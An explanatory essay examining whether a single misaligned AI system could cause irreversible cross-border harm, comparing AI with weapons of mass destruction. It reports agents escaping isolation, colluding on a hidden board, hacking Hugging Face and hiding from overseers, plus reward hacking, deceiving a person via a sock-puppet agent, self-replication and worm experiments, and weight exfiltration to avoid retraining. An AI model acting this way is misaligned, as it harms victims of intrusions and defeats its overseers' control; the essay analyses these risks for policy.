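# Could One Misaligned AI System Cause Harm That No Country Can Prevent Alone? The Argument and the Comparison with Weapons of Mass Destruction

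## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. Researchers call such systems misaligned. One argument for international cooperation on AI is that a single badly misaligned system, built anywhere in the world, could cause irreversible harm across borders. No country could protect itself through its own precautions alone, so each has an interest in how carefully the others build AI. People who make this argument often compare AI with nuclear and biological weapons, and some want governments to control it in a similar way.

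With its premises numbered, the argument is this:

1. One misaligned AI system can be enough to cause harm on a catastrophic scale.
2. The harm can cross borders and become irreversible.
3. No national safeguard suffices against a system built elsewhere. (A national safeguard is a measure that one state can take without the consent or help of others, such as a law, a defence or a trade restriction.)

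Conclusion: each country's safety depends on the precautions of others.

Critics who doubt that software could do catastrophic damage will reject premise 1. Others may accept that it could, but reject premise 2 because they think engineers could contain the damage where it began or repair it afterwards. Premise 3 makes the danger a problem of international politics. River floods also cross borders, but a country downstream can protect itself by building dykes, without any other country's permission.

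The premises describe what can happen but not how likely it is, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to give up for safety. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and call that risk unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about advanced AI for many years, and their proposal goes well beyond the conclusion above. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and argue that the halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

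One can accept the conclusion without supporting the halt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race with China. On this view, a country's own precautions help but are not enough. Countries may also take too few of them, because each bears the whole burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *China-related AI safety and governance*.

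### Models, agents and loss of control

An AI model is a computer program that takes in data and generates outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. Developers train it on data rather than writing most of its rules by hand. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which make up the finished model. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions and stress that no one can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal.

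Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. Each running copy is an instance, and thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights. The phrase "one misaligned system" can therefore mislead, because the fault may lie in a single set of weights while many instances act on it in different places. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download and modify these open-weight models, and the developers cannot recall them.

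The systems at issue here are agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as systems that make plans, carry out multi-step tasks, and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, using the web or handing work to other agents. A model that only answers questions, by contrast, needs a person to act on its answers.

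In the same document, alignment means making or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, with a current emphasis on behaviour. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, whether or not anyone means harm. "Aims" here means what the system's behaviour tends towards across many situations, and does not imply malice or consciousness.

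The emphasis on behaviour has a weakness, because developers observe behaviour mainly in tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer may therefore release a misaligned system in good faith, and the country that neglects its precautions may be mistaken about what it has built without being reckless or hostile.

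Proponents worry most about loss of control, a state in which nobody can correct or stop an AI system without unacceptable losses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on safety engineering, reproduces two slightly different official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A model that briefly escaped its operators' control might meet the first definition but not the second, which is stricter. Premise 2 claims that the harm can become irreversible, so it requires something close to the stricter definition.

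The phrase "at acceptable cost" matters because people may have an off switch that they don't dare to use. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprinted a scenario in which people come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". People in the scenario lose control by drifting into dependence, without any machine rebelling or escaping. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote the passage. Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but still took the passage seriously.

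### Misalignment, misuse and ordinary software failures

The argument does not cover misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to cause harm. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still under way at the time (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If Burnham is right, the attack was misuse, because the tools did what the attackers wanted.

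Misalignment can occur without an attacker, even when the stakes are trivial. Scher and colleagues give the example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits an unintended solution to its task. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Scher and colleagues note that current models still show such behaviour, although developers have tried hard to train it out. This is evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended aims, though not yet that the unintended ones lead to catastrophe.

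Accidents can also cause harm across borders, so this feature alone does not distinguish misaligned AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world within hours. But the update pursued no aim and did not work around the engineers who withdrew it. The crashed computers stayed as they were until people repaired them.

The categories can overlap. If a criminal releases an AI agent and then cannot stop it, misuse has led to loss of control. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Governments can fight misuse by keeping capable systems away from malicious people, but that does little against misalignment, because a well-meaning developer can build a misaligned system by accident.

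Scher and colleagues also distinguish the risks of advanced AI by severity. They count misuse, mass unemployment, war and AI-assisted tyranny among the large risks, but think humanity could probably survive them. They consider future systems that could permanently disempower humanity a greater and more irreversible danger. The urgency of that danger depends on a further claim, that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully defend.

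### What the comparison with weapons claims

In 1948, the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990). The definition also covers "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed.

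An AI system that nobody aimed at anything would probably not fall under that clause. The clause requires that the thing be a weapon and that its effects be comparable to those of the atomic bomb. A catastrophe would meet the second condition. But people ordinarily use "weapon" to mean something made or used to do harm, and a misaligned system might come from a company that was trying to build an office assistant.

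According to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay proposed a looser wording to the commission, which would have covered "any instrument or invention" that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. A sufficiently destructive AI system would fit that wording whatever its makers intended, but the 1948 definition kept the word "weapons". The comparison between misaligned AI and weapons of mass destruction is therefore an analogy, and its value depends on how similar the two are.

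It also runs together three claims that need separate arguments:

- AI could be as destructive as weapons of mass destruction.
- AI could help people make such weapons.
- Governments should control AI in the way they control such weapons.

The worry that AI could help people make weapons is well founded. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But this is misuse, which would remain a problem even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. The question here is whether misaligned AI could be as destructive as these weapons, and whether governments should control it in the same way.

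Whether AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons is a separate question from whether the same rules could control it. Joy observed that nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information. Nuclear treaties can take advantage of those requirements. If inspectors had nothing comparable to count or guard for AI, the same rules could fail.

### From early warnings to the present

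The idea that AI might surpass its makers is older than the comparison with weapons. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 what he called an "intelligence explosion". Machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and each improvement would reveal further ones until human intelligence was far behind. Good's idea is one way to support premise 1, since it would explain how a single system could become powerful enough to matter on its own. Rendall and colleagues take it seriously but call future capabilities highly uncertain, and they cite sceptics who reject the idea of an explosion.

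Joy added the danger of copying to the argument. He contrasted robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, writing that "A bomb is blown up only once", whereas one robot can become many. He expected both accidents and abuses, and thought small groups would be able to cause either. He wrote that runaway copying of ordinary software would at worst disable a machine or take down a network, and he feared the newer technologies because they could do substantial damage in the physical world. This distinction is less reassuring now that health, energy and water services depend on networks, which is why the British government is toughening its cybersecurity rules for them.

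The comparison with weapons reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not signed.

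The signatories endorsed less than people sometimes attribute to them. Their sentence does not mention misalignment, so someone worried only about terrorists using AI could have signed it. It does not mention borders either, but the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the press release that reducing the risk "will require global action" and pointed to past cooperation against nuclear war. In one respect the signatories went further than the argument needs, because they spoke of extinction and Premise 1 requires only a catastrophe.

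*Today’s AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack a "misleadingly simple analogy" that encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, whose effects would cascade slowly and uncertainly through global systems. The objection is fair about speed and drama, but it hardly weakens the case for cooperation, because a nuclear winter would reach countries that had no part in the war. Premises 2 and 3 describe this kind of exposure.

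Governments took up parts of the argument later in 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States, China and 27 other signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", and they distinguished intentional misuse from unintended problems of control. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected this and similar statements from both countries. A Chinese standards committee, for instance, told AI providers to be cautious about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. A group of Chinese and Western scientists wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system "including all copies". Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that influential people in both countries hold such views, but not how many do.

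The argument now has academic, activist and official advocates. Rendall and colleagues address scholars of international relations, who they say have neglected the risk of losing control of AI. They write that an AI race shares two dangers with earlier arms races, being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war, but adds a new one, that humanity loses control of the technology altogether. Scher and colleagues offer a draft treaty.

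The most prominent official voice is Burnham, who on 30 November 2026 called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham also warned of systems that could build themselves without human direction, which is close to Good's idea from 1965. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". It would commit countries to human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, but it would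 not halt anything, unlike the treaty Scher and colleagues propose.

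## Whether one misaligned system could be enough

Whether one misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe depends on what counts as one system. It could mean a single instance, all instances running the same weights, or everything one developer runs, which may include several models.

If "one system" means a single instance, premise 1 is hard to believe. An instance normally works on one task, with the tools and computing time its operator has given it, and stops when the time runs out. But developers rarely run only one instance of a capable model, and a fault in the weights is present in every copy. If thousands of copies caused a disaster together, it would still result from a failure of one developer's precautions. The argument is about whether countries depend on each other's precautions, so "one system" should include all the copies of a model.

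### Why copies fail together

Suppose a fraud needs ten employees to go along with it, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten take part is one in ten billion. Suppose instead that the fraud needs ten copies of one AI model, and there is a 10% chance that training has produced a model that would go along. If the copies behave identically, the chance that all ten take part is 10%. Copies of a real model fall between the two cases, because they receive different instructions and encounter different things in their work.

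Copies of an AI model can fail together without communicating. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models. A fault in one hospital's system would then appear in many hospitals at about the same time, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world at once.

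Communication between copies of an AI system adds to the problem, because one copy can pass on what it has found to the rest. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Geoffrey Hinton argues that AI systems can share knowledge instantly across many copies, which people cannot do.

One advantage of a shared fault is that the developer can withdraw every copy it controls as soon as it finds the fault. This helps only if the developer finds it in time.

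### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of how copies behave together comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to find out what they were capable of. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

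The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, although OpenAI had allowed neither. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. They closed the gaps they knew of, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

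On 8 July the agents got round their isolation again and set up a new message board. OpenAI later asked three outside researchers to study what happened there. Two work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available.

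The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and had spread through several groups of its servers by the next day. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms.

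OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did not stop it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

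Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July, 13 days after the escape and 10 days after the intrusion. OpenAI then quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs.

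The incident supports the worry about correlated failure. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A few declined, and one wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for any agent that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so. If 700 people had spent days breaking into a company, at least one of them would very likely have told somebody.

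The agents also influenced one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation to continue. So even a copy that starts out behaving well might not restrain the others.

OpenAI found afterwards that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also found that its current monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. These findings suggest that ordinary use is much safer than the tests were. They are less reassuring about premise 1, which concerns what can happen when a developer's precautions fall short, because in this case a leading developer left out precautions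 it already had.

Agents had shown such behaviour before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they escaped from test environments.

### Whether the agents were only chasing a test score

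A more ordinary explanation of the incident is that the agents were trying to pass a test and went much too far. OpenAI gave this explanation from the start, saying that the models had become "hyperfocused" on the test solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI's later account largely attributes the attack to reward hacking.

The agents write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could look there for why they attacked Hugging Face. Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. Most joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked. The attack was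 unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer.

One of the main coordinating agents seemed to stop pursuing the attack when the attack turned up nothing useful for the test. A system seeking power for its own sake would probably have continued.

Chasing a test score does not fully explain what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all mentioned the scorer, but 66 also mentioned a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

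The ordinary explanation also weakens premise 1 less than it may seem to, because a system does not need grand ambitions to do great harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more resources and freedom of action can be useful to a system whatever its final objective is. A test score is a trivial objective, but it was enough to set off an attack on another company.

An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to keep control of a company's servers after the test ends, and a lasting takeover would require goals that continue beyond the task. Explaining an agent's behavior by such a limited goal therefore considerably weakens the case for a takeover, but it does little to rule out a very destructive accident.

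### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

An attack on one company falls far short of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step toward catastrophe "does not automatically support the entire pathway". They also distinguish recoverable disasters, however terrible, from extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human influence. A recoverable disaster would be enough for premise 1. The table sets out one route to catastrophe and how far along it publicly known events had gone by December 2026.

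| Step | Observed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue an aim that nobody gave them | Yes | The July attack; the 44 incidents in METR's report |
| Many copies act together | Yes | About 700 agents in the attack |
| They break into systems outside their developer | Yes | Hugging Face and other platforms |
| The developer notices too late to prevent harm | Yes | OpenAI's alert came eight days after the intrusion |
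| They keep a hidden operation going despite efforts to remove it | Not in full | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, but OpenAI had not known what it was removing |
| They control enough infrastructure, weapons or AI development to cause a catastrophe | No | |
| People can neither stop them nor repair the harm | No | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI quarantined the model |

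Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the July incident was closer to a full AI takeover than it looks. In a personal assessment at the end of August 2026, she wrote that it felt like more than half of the way there from the reward hacking that was publicly known six months earlier, such as single agents editing the tests they had to pass. She was considering the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how far they would go to deceive others.

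In Cotra's scenario, agents at an AI company first set up a hidden operation on its computers. They then weaken the company's security and bring newer, more capable models into the operation. Staff, unaware of this, hand over more and more of their work, until the hidden operation controls how the company develops AI. If governments and armies depend on the company's systems by then, the agents could seize power by force. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of setting up the hidden operation within six months, but this is not a forecast that they would take over in that time.

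Cotra's "more than half" is an impression of distance, not a probability. It also assumes that the next jump in behaviour could be as large as the last one, though OpenAI and others have since been trying to prevent such a jump. Cotra observed that the July agents had not tried very hard to hide from people. This worried her because they probably could have, and future agents may give less warning.

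Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he put the risk for the next year alone at closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

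Christiano came to this view after long expecting AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But such estimates cannot be checked against past takeovers, and his depend heavily on very fast progress. Constantin reports that Christiano puts the odds of superintelligence arriving in the next year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. He also spoke of AI systems in the plural, which could come from several developers, so his forecast is better evidence that the danger is serious than that one system would be enough.

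The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), by contrast, found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. It also found that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. The report came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

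In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains to outsiders. The report covers three dangers, including misalignment in high-stakes settings, and rates the risk of catastrophe from such misalignment as low. METR, the organisation where Cotra works, agreed with this rating as a best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

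This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but the reassurance will wear off as models improve. Sienicki and Sienicki express the general point as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the ability of AI systems at time t to do things with serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity, so the formula can't be used to predict when the danger becomes acute. A widening gap may be harmless for a while if control started with a comfortable margin. But if a model is safe mainly because C_AI is low, as METR judged, its developer has to raise C_control before the next model arrives.

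METR and Cotra disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think people have been safe largely because AI systems have had limited capabilities, but Cotra expects those limits to disappear soon.

### Many failures at once, or human help

One may still object that a catastrophe would need too many things to go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki list six kinds of failure that could combine: failures of alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. If each had a 10% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of all six happening would be one in a million. People are also spread across the world and can adapt, so even a very large disaster would leave many of them able to respond.

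The weak point in this objection is its assumption of independence, as it was with the ten employees. In July, OpenAI ran its test without its usual safeguards or the monitoring that would have caught the agents, largely because it was relying on the isolation to hold. When the isolation failed, several other barriers were already missing. A developer rushing to keep up with its rivals could easily repeat that mistake.

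The barrier that held was Hugging Face, a separate organisation with its own staff and systems and every reason to look for intruders. It shut the agents out while OpenAI was still unaware of them. The objection is right that independent organisations make a catastrophe much less likely, but it is less clear how long they will stay independent. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. If defenders everywhere come to depend on a few models, a fault in one of those models could disable both an attack's victims and its investigators at once.

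The other version of the objection is that software cannot do much in the physical world without human help. People have to run laboratories, repair power stations and pay electricity bills. This does limit present systems, and nothing that happened in July overcame it.

But an AI system may be able to get help by deceit. In his Toronto lectures, Christiano described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a person stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), it also set up a second agent that posed as a user of the product to persuade the person that the request was reasonable. The July agents were more restrained. One suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another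 objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Agents evidently deceive people in some cases and hold back in others, so we can't rely much on their restraint.

A misaligned system could probably get most of the human help it needed without setting out to deceive the people helping it. On the route Cotra describes, staff keep supplying computers and handing over work because the systems are useful, as they do today. They could stop if they knew what they were supporting. In July, OpenAI kept supplying its own agents with computing power for eight days after they had broken into another company.

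## Whether a misaligned system could spread beyond recall

Premise 2 holds that the harm can cross borders and become irreversible. It is easy to believe that it can cross borders. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describe a test in which an AI model copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in less than three hours. Irreversibility needs more argument, and it could come about in several ways:

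- Copies of the system run in more places than its developer or any government can find and stop. The system has then spread beyond recall.
- The system does damage that nobody can repair, such as killing people or destroying the only records of something.
- People come to depend on the system so heavily that they cannot afford to switch it off.

A misaligned system would have to escape to spread beyond recall, but not to cause other kinds of harm. For example, a model that helps run a power grid could cause a long and deadly blackout while still running where its operator installed it.

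Dependence could grow gradually, as in the scenario Joy reprinted. Suppose hospitals in thirty countries relied on one model and someone discovered a serious fault in it. Each country would have to choose between living with the fault and losing the service. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make the loss of control permanent. People may still have the right to overrule the system, a replacement ready, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A government can check for these in advance, for example by finding out whether its hospitals could work for a week without the model.

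Premise 2 could therefore be true even if no AI system ever escaped. Escape still matters because a developer can withdraw only the copies it controls.

### What a system needs in order to spread

To spread without human help, an AI system needs a copy of its weights, computers to run them on, and money to pay for the computers unless it can hijack them. It also needs persistence, the ability to keep running when people try to remove it.

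Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its RepliBench tests on a similar list. The tasks included passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and to keep their access.

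RepliBench tested the skills needed for self-replication separately and in simplified form, so a high score did not show that a model could replicate itself. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on detecting uncontrolled AI agents, RepliBench's developers concluded in 2025 that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but might within a few generations.

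Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested self-replication from start to finish. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves and use this ability to avoid being shut down. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested the complete task again, and Air and colleagues report that a smaller Alibaba model succeeded in 70% of attempts.

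Pan and colleagues warned that people would eventually lose control of such systems if they ignored the risk. Their experiments showed much less, because the agents already had access to the computers they copied themselves to. Copying a large file and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator. An escaped system would first have to get into computers whose owners don't want it there.

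Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade added this step in 2026. They told an agent to break into a server through a faulty web application, find login details, and install a working copy of a model and the software that lets it act. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. Excluding attempts the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

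In the tests behind the 81% figure, Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, because they run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights. When Qwen models tried to copy themselves, the best result was 33%, from a model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. This was the model that spread from Canada to India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start, and each copy passed the instruction on to the next.

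A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. But an escaped system could keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used a small open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine. Only 44% of its break-in attempts succeeded, but in 15 week-long trials it copied itself to an average of about 20 of the 33 machines on a test network, because new copies kept retrying the machines that earlier copies had failed to enter.

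Both experiments made things easy for the AI. The servers in Palisade's test had simple flaws and no defences. Every machine in the worm's network had at least one flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues also provided tools for copying the worm, because the model often made mistakes when setting up its own software.

| Need | What tests show | What remains difficult |
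|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open-weight models can copy their own weights to another machine | A closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer |
| Computing power | Agents can take over machines with known kinds of flaws | Few machines that can be reached over the internet have suitable chips |
| Money | Models did well on simplified tasks in 2025, and a worm on stolen machines needs no money | Real banks and cloud providers can investigate and close accounts |
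| Persistence | Models struggled with it in 2025 | Neither of the 2026 experiments included people trying to remove the copies |

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers with the right chips that an agent can reach and break into. They gave their agents the address of each target, so they did not test whether the agents could find such servers.

### Breaking into a well-defended network

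Recent tests suggest that good defences are less of an obstacle than they were a few months ago. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest, called Zero Energy, without human help.

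AISI and a security company spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI knew of none in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra still got through in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, never succeeded.

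GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest attempt took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before in its test networks.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not reflect what the public versions would do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

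The lack of safeguards matters less for misalignment than for misuse, because such safeguards mainly stop a model from obeying malicious users. It is more important that there was no security team, since 15 hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and lock it out.

Other tests found clearer limits. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, but none of the "Elite" ones. An escaped system could choose the easiest targets, though, so it would not need to solve the hardest problems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in summer 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details.

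### Whether a system would try to spread

A system that can copy itself might never do so unless someone tells it to. The agents in Palisade's test followed instructions, and people built the worm. These experiments measured capability, so they provide little evidence about how likely an AI is to copy itself without instructions.

Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The tendency evidently depends heavily on the situation, and developers cannot test every situation a model will meet.

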